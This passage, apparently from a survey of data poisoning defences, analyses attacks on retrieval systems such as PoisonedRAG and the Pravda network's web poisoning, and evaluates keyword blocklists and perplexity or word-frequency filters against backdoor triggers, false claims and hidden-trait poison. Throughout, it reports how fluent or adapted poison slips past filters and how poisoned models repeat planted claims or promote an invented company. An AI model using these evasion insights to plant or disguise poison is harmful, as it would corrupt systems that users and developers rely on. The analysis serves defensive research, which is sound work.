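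*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested somewhat larger models by placing harmful technical instructions among five ordinary documents. The attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude means little. Success was determined partly by an automatic check for overlap with the planted instructions. A separate judge found a safety violation in only one of Claude's 15 answers, so Claude may often have repeated parts of the planted text without telling the user to act on it.

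### Machine-optimised strings and fluent prose

Zou and colleagues compared PoisonedRAG with attacks that met only one of the conditions. Every attack planted five texts per question. Each cell of the table gives the share of the five fetched texts that were planted, then the attack success rate with PaLM 2.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| String optimised to match questions | 99% / 1% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 3% |
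| String optimised to steer a model | 0% / 2% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |
| Fluent false passage, not adapted for retrieval | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| PoisonedRAG | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

Strings optimised to match questions filled nearly every place in the retrieved results but almost never produced the attacker's answer, because they contained no claim for the model to repeat. Strings optimised to steer a model were not retrieved, so they did not reach it. Fluent prose could produce the attacker's answer once retrieved, and much of it was retrieved. On Natural Questions, the unadapted prose had a success rate higher than its share of the retrieved places, since one or two planted passages are often enough to produce the attacker's answer.

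On HotpotQA, ordinary false prose did as well as the full attack. HotpotQA questions tend to name specific people and works, so a passage that answers a question may closely resemble it without adjustment. A false article written by someone who knows nothing about embeddings could therefore have the same effect as a deliberate attack.

Odd-looking strings can still help a poisoned passage get retrieved. Zou and colleagues tested a version of PoisonedRAG in which the attacker had access to the retrieval program and used optimised strings to raise the passages' scores. Planted passages made up a slightly larger share of the retrieved texts on two of the collections, but with PaLM 2 the attack's success rate never improved, and it fell by five points on HotpotQA. The main version had already left little room for improvement. Its passages repeat the target question, which helps them get retrieved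 but also makes them easy to detect, as Jung and colleagues point out.

The two conditions can also work against each other. Qian started with the passage that ranked first for each question and added a sentence containing the false claim. The altered passage reached the top ten only 38.2% of the time, because the new sentence changed the embedding of the whole passage. When Qian optimised the wording first, the rate rose to 84.6% and the passages remained nearly as fluent as ordinary text, so machine optimisation does not always produce gibberish.

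### Attacks tuned to one corpus

Thornton studied how much an attack depends on the documents already in the corpus. The attack uses two planted documents, and both have to reach the model. Thornton counted an attempt as an overall success only if the system fetched both for the target question and fetched them for no more than 30% of harmless questions.

The first corpus held 67,941 posts from a forum on computer security, and the second held 96,561 general articles from Wikipedia. In nine attempts on each, the system fetched both planted documents four times from the forum and all nine times from Wikipedia. The planted documents were about security, so in the forum they competed with thousands of genuine posts on the same subject. Wikipedia had little to compete with them, so the system also fetched them for harmless questions about security. By Thornton's definition, one attempt succeeded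 on the forum and none on Wikipedia.

A further 25 attempts on a 2,000-article sample of Wikipedia gave the same result, and Thornton concludes that a general corpus is itself a defence. That conclusion seems too strong, because the planted documents reached the model every time. The attempts failed only because the system fetched the documents so often that they were conspicuous. An attacker who didn't mind being noticed eventually would still have succeeded.

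Thornton then tried the attack on 156,777 documents from a large network-security vendor. Three attacks prepared for other corpora failed because the system never retrieved the planted documents. In three others, prepared with the vendor system's own embedding model, the planted documents ranked first or second. Thornton attributes the failures partly to the vendor's text being full of product names, code and configuration commands that the planted documents lacked.

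However, the failed attacks were also made with a different embedding model, so the case doesn't show how much the corpus mattered. Qian separated the two by keeping the corpus fixed and changing only the retrieval program. Passages optimised for one program still reached the top ten in five others 64.7% of the time on average. Changing the embedding model therefore doesn't necessarily stop an attack, although Qian's passages were of a different kind from Thornton's. Three scenarios are also too few to rely on. A company with an unusual corpus may be harder to attack from outside, but an attacker who can read its public documentation and guess its embedding model has much of what the successful attacks used.

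### Adding keyword search

Comparing embeddings is only one way to search. An older method, BM25, scores a document by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid retrieval combines the two:

$$\text{score}(Q, T) = \alpha\, v(Q, T) + (1 - \alpha)\, b(Q, T),$$

where $v$ is the embedding score and $b$ the BM25 score of document $T$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Suppose a planted document scores 0.95 on embeddings but only 0.10 on shared words, while a genuine one scores 0.80 and 0.60. With embeddings alone, the planted document wins. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it gets 0.695 and the genuine document 0.74.

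Thornton tested this on the security forum with 50 attacks optimised only for embeddings. Ordinary embedding search fetched both planted documents in 19 cases. Hybrid search never fetched both, whether $\alpha$ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

When Thornton optimised the attack for both kinds of score, hybrid search fetched both documents in all 25 attempts. Overall success, which also requires staying within the limit on harmless questions, was 20% at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 44% at $\alpha = 0.3$. *Semantic Chameleon* compares these figures with the 38% for embedding search and concludes that hybrid retrieval makes attacks considerably harder. But the 38% counts only whether the system fetched both documents, and overall success against embedding search was 6%. Thornton also tested the new attack on a sample of only 2,000 posts, where reaching the top five is easier. These results therefore don't show that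 hybrid retrieval helps against an attacker who prepares for it.

Fluent poisoned passages may get past hybrid retrieval without special preparation, because a passage that discusses a question's subject in normal prose will share many of the question's words. In Qian's experiment, hybrid retrieval reduced the share of planted passages in the top ten from 84.6% to 79.2%, and endorsement of the false answer from 57.5% to 52.3%. It is probably still worth having, since many systems already use it to improve search results, but mainly as protection against documents that match a question's embedding but not its vocabulary.

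### Retrieval from the open web

A chatbot that searches the web draws on pages that anyone can publish, so an attacker doesn't need to break into a fixed corpus. The attacker's page does have to rank well in a search. The invented hot dog champion and the false report of Donald Trump's death both reached users this way.

The best-known dispute concerns Pravda, a Russian network of websites. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in early 2025 that the network was flooding the internet with Kremlin narratives so that language models would use them. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini and Copilot. The chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (2026), by the bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka.

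One objection to relying heavily on such figures is that they may reflect data voids, subjects on which little reliable text exists. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from an organisation that tracks disinformation, describes how chatbots asked about such a subject fetch whatever sites cover it, including sites that propagandists created for the purpose. A data void makes both conditions easier to meet. If no reliable page about the ferry existed, a planted page could reach the top five with a low score, and no other retrieved page would contradict it.

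GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects of this kind. Each model repeated contested or false claims from sites run by or aligned with the Kremlin in about 70% of its 128 answers. Neither this figure nor NewsGuard's 33% is an estimate for ordinary questions, because GDI was looking for gaps in coverage and NewsGuard's figure concerned claims that the network was already spreading.

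In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report that, in a larger, automated study, leading chatbots repeated and cited Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested. This was true even for questions about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, and more so for general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro say that earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they used too few models and questions.

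Data voids therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless the narratives Greene and Shapiro chose had much better coverage than the ones NewsGuard chose. Chatbots may also have improved since early 2025. The think tank Demos found a rate between the extremes, according to InternetUA's summary. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian foundation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, and 52% directly refuted them.

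The language of the question also affects which sources appear in the answer. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of the Russian answers, 9.8% of the English answers and 4.0% of the Latvian answers. An answer may cite a source without endorsing it, but a gap this large suggests that an average across languages can hide a serious problem in one of them. The share did not rise before the election, and the paper attributes the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

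None of this is good evidence that Pravda has changed what models learn in training. Researchers could test that by asking the same questions with search switched off.

### Removing a planted document

The owner of a private retrieval corpus can delete a planted document and its embedding, and the next search will not return it. The owner also has to clear any saved copies of the document and of answers based on it. Anyone who has already read a wrong answer may still believe it.

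Finding a poisoned document is harder than deleting it. Zou and colleagues note that checking the retrieved texts after every wrong answer would take a lot of time, because models make mistakes for many other reasons. But if the system records what it retrieves, an investigator with one suspicious answer has only five or ten documents to read. An investigator examining a trained model has no such list, and the answer could reflect any of billions of training documents.

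A company whose chatbot searches the open web can exclude pages from the search results. GDI suggests using a regularly updated list of sites that investigators have linked to hostile states. Such a list takes effect at the next search, but it only blocks sites that someone has already identified.

Neither step changes a model that has already trained on the document. If a crawler copied a false article before the company excluded the site, a model trained on that copy might still repeat the claim after it no longer appears in the search results.

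## Keyword filters: how they work and what they miss

A list of blocked websites is one kind of keyword filter. Other kinds look for words in the text itself.

### From a list to a decision

A list can contain words, phrases, web addresses or regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many different strings. The regular expression `colou?r`, for example, matches both "color" and "colour", because the question mark makes the "u" optional. Other patterns match anything in the form of a telephone number.

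The program usually normalises the text first, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. It may change capitals to lower case, strip accents and replace look-alike characters with standard letters. It also needs a rule for where a match can start and end. A filter for "lion" that matches parts of words will flag "million" and "rebellion", while one that matches only whole words will miss "lions" unless the list includes it too.

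The last step is to decide how many matches are too many. Suppose a 200-word note contains two listed words and a 5,000-word hospital report contains five. A filter that removes documents with three or more matches removes the report and keeps the note. A filter that removes documents in which listed words exceed 0.5% of the text removes the note and keeps the report, because the share is 1% in the note and 0.1% in the report. Counting matches is therefore more likely to remove long documents, while measuring their share can miss a short poisoned passage on a long page, such as a comment under an article.

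An address filter can classify a page without reading it, and one entry in its list can cover a whole website. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the OSCAR web corpus used a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses. The list comes from a collection that schools also use to control internet access, and its maintainer updates the collection two or three times a week.

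Keyword filters are popular mainly because they take little compute. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's pretraining data. The method that needed the least compute measured how densely a document mentioned names from a list. Keyword filters also find a known string every time, and an engineer can explain each removal by pointing to the entry that caused it.

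A keyword list takes few resources to run, but it may add little to a better filter already in use. When Chen and colleagues added their list of names to a trained classifier, the results did not consistently improve, possibly because the classifier already caught most of the same documents.

### The word list behind C4

The best-known example of a word list doing damage comes from C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), a collection of web pages from April 2019. Its developers tried to exclude offensive text by removing every page that contained any word on a list of obscene terms. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

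*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 with and without this filter. The filter cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. Removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for pages that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

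Much of the text the filter removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into groups with similar vocabulary, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. The filter also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets labeled the dialects, so many labels may be wrong, but these errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build web corpora.

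Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same list to web pages from August 2024, this time removing single sentences. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Part of this gap reflects the list's purpose, since the Western women whose mentions it removed were most often pornographic actors. A second list, from research on hate speech, flagged quite different sentences, and one of its five most frequent matches was "married to".

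### Deep Ignorance: a list followed by a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of a recent keyword filter. The researchers wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model whose weights anyone could download, so that nobody could restore that knowledge with a little fine-tuning. The filter was designed to remove a topic rather than poisoned text. Much of what it targeted was honest scientific writing by people who had no reason to hide the subject.

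The researchers started with 15,231 papers that experts had chosen as examples of the topic. A language model extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in general text, then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers. The final list had 6,178 entries, including "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine".

In the full version of the filter, a document with fewer than two listed terms goes straight into the corpus. A document with two or more goes to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled examples. The classifier reads the document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above a threshold. Since the list clears more than 90% of documents, the slower classifier reads only the rest. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to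 train the main model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried the list without the classifier, removing every document that contained two or more of its terms. This removed 8.42% of the 409,935,485 pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. In a shorter final stage of training, on a mixture with more scientific text, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%, and a more lenient threshold to 2.02%.

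In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98% of the on-topic ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on topic. The researchers did not measure the second figure on the real corpus, where it was probably much lower. With the lenient threshold, the classifier rejected only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about one in nine of those the list had flagged.

The filter worked as its designers intended. In one test, models rated four possible answers to each question about the unwanted biology. A model trained on unfiltered data chose correctly 36.3% of the time, while one trained on data filtered with the list alone scored 24.4%, no better than guessing. Average scores on general tests hardly changed, at 56.1% without filtering and 55.5% with it.

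Filters can remove a lot of harmless text without those averages showing it. For example, the list and classifier together removed a news report about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a question on the programming site Stack Exchange about protecting software from reverse engineering.

A filter that caught 98% of poisoned documents would be a good defence, because an attacker who needed 250 documents in the corpus would have to get 12,500 as far as the filter. But the 98% is for documents whose vocabulary the researchers could learn from thousands of examples, and whose writers were not trying to avoid a keyword list. A developer facing new poison doesn't have those examples and can't assume that the attacker isn't trying to avoid the list.

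Filtering the training corpus also does not remove anything from a retrieval corpus. The filtered models could still answer questions about the unwanted biology when given a passage containing the answer. A developer who wants to keep a topic or a poisoned document away from a model has to filter both corpora.

### Odd strings that nobody has listed

Poison triggered by an odd string seems the easiest kind for a keyword filter to catch, because a program can search for a rare string. But the developer has to know which string to search for, and there are about 209 billion possible eight-letter code words.

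Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran poisoned data from three published attacks through copies of the filters used to build several well-known corpora. In one set, film reviews containing a rare trigger word passed the C4 filters, including the word list, exactly as often as the same reviews without the trigger. The other two text pipelines did no better. This is expected, because a list of obscene words would not normally include an attacker's trigger word.

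A filter that flags every word missing from an approved list will also flag legitimate words. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried something similar on computer code, which is full of invented names for functions and variables. They used the names in half of a large collection of real code as the approved list and checked the names in the other half against it. The method flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as fabricated. Ordinary prose has fewer invented words, but it still contains surnames, brand names and spelling mistakes that no list covers completely.

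### False claims in ordinary words

A false claim normally uses the same vocabulary as a true one. The planted passage about the ferry differs from a correct one only in the year, 2003 instead of 1998, and a developer can't block every page that mentions 2003. Adding the whole false sentence to the filter would catch exact copies but miss a version with the words reordered.

The output of Poison Fountain, the protest project described earlier, shows the problem on a larger scale. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from its service in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found errors in 68% of those, including invented facts and broken logic. One fluent sports report described a game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

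Of the project's prose, 50.8% passed the C4 filters. Most of it was in the style of technical documentation, and real technical documentation passed at a similar rate, 55.3%. The filters removed many documents of both kinds because of formatting unrelated to the errors. The researchers did not train a model on the text, so its effect on a model is unknown.

Each error the researchers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, so adding the errors to a word list would not have helped much. Blocking "Fort Worth Astros", for example, would have removed only one response. The strings that did recur were harmless, such as software licences and the names of real organisations.

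People describe a subject in more ways than a keyword list is likely to cover, even when they aren't trying to hide it. In another part of their study, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 931,640 Reddit posts for actions against AI, such as poisoning data or boycotting a product. Their 62 patterns matched 23,913 posts, but only 3,312 described such an action. They then checked 2,000 unmatched posts and found 31 more that did. At that rate, the search missed roughly 14,000 relevant posts, about four times as many as it found. This estimate is rough because it rests on 31 posts, but the patterns probably missed many posts just because of how they were worded.

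Filtering text in several languages multiplies the work, because each language needs its own synonyms, inflections and slang. Translating an English list is not enough, since a word that is rare and suspicious in one language may have a common, harmless equivalent in another.

### What a longer list costs

Adding synonyms to a keyword filter catches more poisoned text but also removes more clean text. Suppose attackers publish 500 pages with a false claim about a vaccine, and a developer removes every page that contains the word "vaccine". If one page in 200 contains the word, this would remove about 2 million pages from a corpus the size of the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Even if that included all 500 poisoned pages, the developer would lose about 4,100 clean pages for each poisoned one.

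Some of the poisoned pages might say "shot" instead. Adding that word to the filter would also remove pages about basketball, photography and films. If 3% of pages contain it, it would match about 12 million pages, some of which other keywords already match, and catch at most a few hundred poisoned ones. These frequencies are made up, but any common word with several meanings causes the same problem.

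Requiring two medical terms would spare the basketball pages but still remove most serious writing about vaccines, including articles that correct the false claim. The filter could also make the remaining poison more influential. If it removed 90% of the clean pages about vaccines but only 80% of the poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the remaining vaccine pages would roughly double.

*DETER* (2026), a paper on keeping medical knowledge out of a model, measured this trade-off. When its filter was strict enough to remove 99% of medical documents in a test, more than half of what it removed was not medical. A threshold that balanced the two kinds of error would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. A simple list of medical words would probably do no better than this filter, which used a score with an adjustable threshold.

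### Traits with no words to list

Hidden-trait poison can leave a keyword filter with nothing to match, as with the number sequences that made a model favour cats.

Ordinary sentences can also carry a preference past a keyword filter. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers gave a model a favourite animal, had it paraphrase existing text, and trained a second model on the paraphrases after checking them for keywords and changes in meaning. The second model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. The researchers suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the model that wrote it.

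Some hidden-trait data contains clues in its wording. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a task in which a model with a preference for lions produced lists of names. Lionel made up 7.9% of the names and Leo 6.0%. A filter that looked for "lion" inside other words would have caught Lionel but not Leo. A language model acting as a judge removed both, along with Samson, who kills a lion in the Bible, and Alison, which has no obvious connection with lions. But a preference can survive even when no mention of its target remains in the data.

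### Removing known poison after an incident

Defenders of keyword filters can argue that the filters are meant for removing known poison rather than discovering new poison. Once an investigator has identified a trigger, a filter can remove every document that contains it. A long random string almost never appears in innocent text, so filtering for one removes hardly anything else. The investigator can also search older copies of the corpus to see how many documents contained the trigger and which websites they came from. Removing the documents can protect the next model trained on the corpus, but not a model that has already trained on them.

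Poison that makes false claims rarely contains a string that is safe to block, so the developer may have to block its source. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend watching for public disclosures, because people who set up poisoning tools often announce them. They found that Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. A developer could have excluded all 564 with three blocklist entries.

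However, Common Crawl had also stored 4,353 documents from two websites run by the developer of Iocaine, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. No post in the study's Reddit data disclosed those websites, so a list based on the posts would have removed only about 11% of the generated documents that the researchers found in the archive.

Poison Fountain is even harder to block by address, because website owners can set up their own sites to pass its text to crawlers. The text then appears under each participating site's address, and the developer has to find those sites one at a time. Blocking a whole site also removes any legitimate material on it. For example, if the poison is a comment on a newspaper's website, blocking the newspaper would also remove years of sound reporting.

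## Filters that score the wording of a document

An invented trigger word is unlikely to be on any blocklist, but it is also unlikely to appear in ordinary writing. Some anomaly filters therefore measure how unusual a document's wording is, which requires a language model or a body of clean text for comparison.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how low those probabilities were for the tokens that actually came next. For a text of $n$ tokens,

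$$\mathrm{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ after reading the tokens before it. The quantity $-\log_2 p_i$ is the token's surprise in bits, which is 1 for a probability of one half, 2 for one quarter, 3 for one eighth, and so on. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise.

Suppose a model reads "The ferry stopped running early" and gives its five tokens these probabilities:

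| Token | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| ferry | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| stopped | 1/32 | 5 |
| running | 1/4 | 2 |
| early | 1/32 | 5 |

The total is 25 bits and the average is 5, so the perplexity is $2^5 = 32$. The model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose each token from 32 equally likely ones. If a rare token with a probability of about one in a million ($2^{-20}$) replaces "early", the total rises to 40 bits, the average to 8, and the perplexity to 256.

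ONION, a defence from 2021, used this effect to clean the inputs to a finished model. *BhashaGuard* (Layek, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes ONION as removing words according to their influence on perplexity. In the example, deleting the rare token would bring the perplexity back down to 32.

Researchers usually use natural logarithms instead of base 2, and call the resulting average surprise the loss. Loss and perplexity rank documents in the same order, so a filter can use either. Some papers report the loss but call it perplexity, which can make gibberish look fluent to a reader who doesn't notice, since a loss of 5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 148.

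### Setting the threshold on reference data

A document's perplexity depends on the model that computes it and on the kind of writing, so no single threshold separates normal text from suspicious text. Developers usually score a set of reference documents and set the threshold at a percentile, such as the 95th, which only 5% of them exceed.

Layek and colleagues tested such a filter on training data for Hindi text classifiers, which label a text as, for example, a positive review or a toxic comment. They put a trigger, either a rare Hindi word or a natural-sounding sentence, into up to 10% of the training examples and gave those examples the wrong label. They then removed every example that scored above the 95th percentile for clean text and retrained the classifiers. Averaged over three scoring models, the attack success rate fell from 53% to 28% for the rare word and from 62% to 35% for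 the sentence.

The filter reduced attack success more than the perplexity scores would suggest. Layek and colleagues had rejected any poisoned example whose perplexity rose by more than 2.5 when they inserted the trigger. The average rise was only 0.6 for the trigger word and 1.2 for the trigger sentence, so most of the poison should have scored about the same as clean text. They measured the change in attack success but not the share of poisoned examples that the filter removed, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from catching poison.

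The best scoring model depended on the trigger. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, did best against the rare word, while Meta's LLaMA-2 did best against the sentence. A developer who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect can't tell which model to use.

### Words that occur too often

A rare word that appears once in a document may be a surname or a spelling mistake. If it appears in fifty documents from the same supplier, it deserves a closer look. Perplexity can't make this distinction because it scores each document separately, but a filter can make it by comparing how often each word occurs in two sets of documents. Draganov and colleagues use the ratio

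$$\mathrm{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w, D_{\text{suspect}})}{f(w, D_{\text{reference}}) + \lambda / N},$$

where $f(w, D)$ is the share of the words in dataset $D$ that are $w$, and $N$ is the size of the reference data. The constant $\lambda$ prevents division by zero when a word is missing from the reference data. The filter removes every document that contains a word whose ratio is above the threshold.

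Suppose a company has 1 million words of new fine-tuning data and 10 million words of trusted text, and sets $\lambda$ to 1. These invented counts show what the filter would find:

| Word | Count in new data | Count in reference data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50,000 | 510,000 | 0.98 |
| ferry | 40 | 380 | 1.05 |
| a spelling mistake | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| the name of a new product | 12 | 1 | 60 |
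| an invented code word | 50 | 0 | 500 |

With a threshold of 100, the filter removes every document that contains the code word and keeps the rest. Its main advantage over a keyword filter is that nobody has to know the code word in advance.

With a threshold of 50, the filter would also remove the documents about the new product. Setting the threshold on clean data, as Draganov and colleagues did, only works if that data covers mostly the same subjects as the new data. If the company bought medical examples and compared them with general text, "catheter" might get a higher ratio than many triggers.

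Draganov and colleagues also tested an idealised version in which the reference data was a clean copy of the suspect data, so the two differed only in the poison. A real developer doesn't have such a copy. They were looking for hidden-trait poison, which is much harder to find than an invented code word.

The filter is less useful for an entire pretraining corpus. For a word that never appears in the reference data, the formula reduces to the word's count in the suspect data times the size of the reference data relative to the suspect data, divided by $\lambda$. The code word above gets $50 \times 10 = 500$. A trigger that appears 250 times in a web corpus would get a ratio of 250 if the reference data were as large as the corpus, but only 2.5 if they were a hundredth of its size. Even with equally large reference data, the corpus would probably contain many harmless names, usernames and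 product codes with similar ratios.

Word counts also don't reveal a trigger made of common words, unless the filter counts phrases too. They don't reveal the false claim about the ferry either, because 2003 is a common number.

### Short insertions in long documents

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a document, so a long document can hide a short odd string. Suppose a 2,000-token page has an average surprise of 5 bits, which gives a perplexity of 32. An attacker replaces 20 of its tokens with gibberish that averages 17 bits per token. The new average is

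$$\frac{1{,}980 \times 5 + 20 \times 17}{2{,}000} = 5.12 \text{ bits},$$

which raises the perplexity only to about 35. Many clean pages would score higher. If a filter instead scores the page in chunks of 100 tokens, and all the gibberish falls in one chunk, that chunk averages 7.4 bits and has a perplexity of about 169.

Scoring a document in chunks makes false alarms more likely. If each chunk of a clean page has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the chunks are independent, the filter has an 18% chance of removing at least one chunk from a 20-chunk page. A developer can correct for this by recording only the highest chunk score of each reference document and using those scores to set the threshold.

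Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, use chunks in a filter for retrieved passages called RAGuard. It cuts each passage in two and computes a score for each part. It flags the passage if the higher score, or the difference between the two, is extreme compared with a random sample of 1,000 passages from the corpus. It also flags passages that are unusually similar to the question. (The scores are losses, although the paper calls them perplexities.)

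The random sample of 1,000 passages came from the corpus that the attacker had already poisoned. This probably did little harm, because only 500 of the roughly 2.7 million passages were planted, and the sample is unlikely to include even one of them. The risk would be greater in a small private corpus.

Cheng and colleagues measured what the chunks contributed by comparing RAGuard with a version that gave each passage a single score. Both versions kept the similarity test. They tested both against PoisonedRAG, with an attacker who knew the retrieval program and could therefore optimise strings for it.

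| Collection | Two chunks: poison missed | Two chunks: clean text removed | Whole passage: poison missed | Whole passage: clean text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.8% | 2.8% | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.6% | 3.9% | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| HotpotQA | 5.9% | 9.9% | 26.4% | 16.9% |

The increase in poison caught is large, and it makes sense for passages that combine an odd string with a fluent false claim. The figures for clean text are less reliable. RAGuard removes a passage if any of its tests flags it, so leaving out a test can't increase the share of clean passages removed. But when Cheng and colleagues left out the test of the higher score, the reported share for Natural Questions rose from 2.8% to 40%. The two figures can't both be right if the rule and the thresholds stayed the same.

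Cutting a document in two also has limited use beyond short passages. In the 2,000-token page above, the half with the gibberish would have a perplexity of about 38, compared with 32 for the other half, so web pages and reports need smaller chunks.

### Gibberish that two filters could remove

Perplexity filters work best on poison that nobody has tried to make readable. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted text of this kind so that the owner of a dataset could find out whether someone else had trained a model on it. The planted documents teach a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although the secret appears in none of them. A program chose the documents' tokens for their effect on the model's weights, producing a jumble of words, fragments and stray punctuation. The method worked in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters when these documents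 made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens.

The poison that Bouaziz and colleagues tested is worded like odd-string poison but, like hidden-trait poison, never states what it teaches. They did not try to disguise it, and they checked how easily a developer could remove it. A quality classifier rated every planted document as low quality. They report that the documents had an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2, and conclude that a perplexity filter could also remove them.

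Those numbers are almost certainly losses rather than perplexities. A perplexity of 8.6 would mean the jumble was easier for the scoring model to predict than most well-edited prose. If the numbers are natural logarithms, they correspond to a perplexity of about 5,400 on average and 490 at the lowest, which fits the text much better because ordinary prose usually scores far lower.

The result is convincing for this poison, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not report how much clean text either filter would remove. A classifier that rates every poisoned document as low quality is less impressive if it also rates half of the web that way. The quality classifier that Graf and colleagues tested, for example, rejected more than half of the pages that reached it.

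### Why fluent poison looks normal

Suppose the planted passage about the ferry has 100 tokens and would have a perplexity of 32 with the correct year, 1998, and that the scoring model assigns the false year, 2003, one-eighth the probability of 1998. The false year then adds 3 bits to the total surprisal, or 0.03 bits per token, and raises the perplexity to about 32.7. If the model's training data didn't mention the ferry, the false year may not raise the perplexity at all.

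Many attackers have a language model write the poison, which tends to make it score better than clean text. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, and other models have usually learned from similar text, so they tend to assign those tokens a high probability too. People choose odder words and make spelling mistakes.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, studied how dishonest contractors could poison a model with well-written answers. They added 25 summaries of product reviews that promoted an invented company to a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. The resulting model promoted the company in 69% of its review summaries, and a smaller model trained on its answers did so in 77%. The poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean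 answers, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have removed clean answers first.

The size of that gap is partly a result of the test. Chaudhari and colleagues used the same model, Gemma2-27B, to write the poisoned answers and to score them, and a model's own writing is likely to score as especially predictable. Scoring with a different model would probably have produced a smaller gap, though that wouldn't necessarily make the poison easier to catch.

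*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack on retrieval systems that improves its planted passages over many rounds. On Natural Questions, with Llama-2-7B as the scoring model, 275 planted passages had an average perplexity of 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1), while 495 clean passages averaged 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1). Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a spread that wide means a few clean passages with very high scores pulled up the average. A typical clean passage probably scored much closer to the planted passages than 29.0 suggests.

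A filter that also removes very predictable text risks discarding standard legal wording, famous quotations, carefully edited reference articles and the large amount of harmless text that people now write with AI. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* found that its planted passages were more fluent than the clean ones in a collection of financial texts, but it warns that reversing the filter there would penalise the most reliable passages.

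A gap in perplexity between planted and clean documents may disappear once an attacker knows about the filter. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured average perplexities of 154.1 for planted documents and 46.6 for clean ones in a financial question-answering collection, but a simple change of form brought the planted documents below the clean average.

Cheng and colleagues report more encouraging results for RAGuard, which still caught about 98% of planted passages on Natural Questions and HotpotQA and 99% on MS-MARCO after people rewrote them by hand to look like clean ones. RAGuard tests a passage's similarity to the question as well as its perplexity, and these figures are for all its tests together, so they don't show that perplexity works on fluent text.

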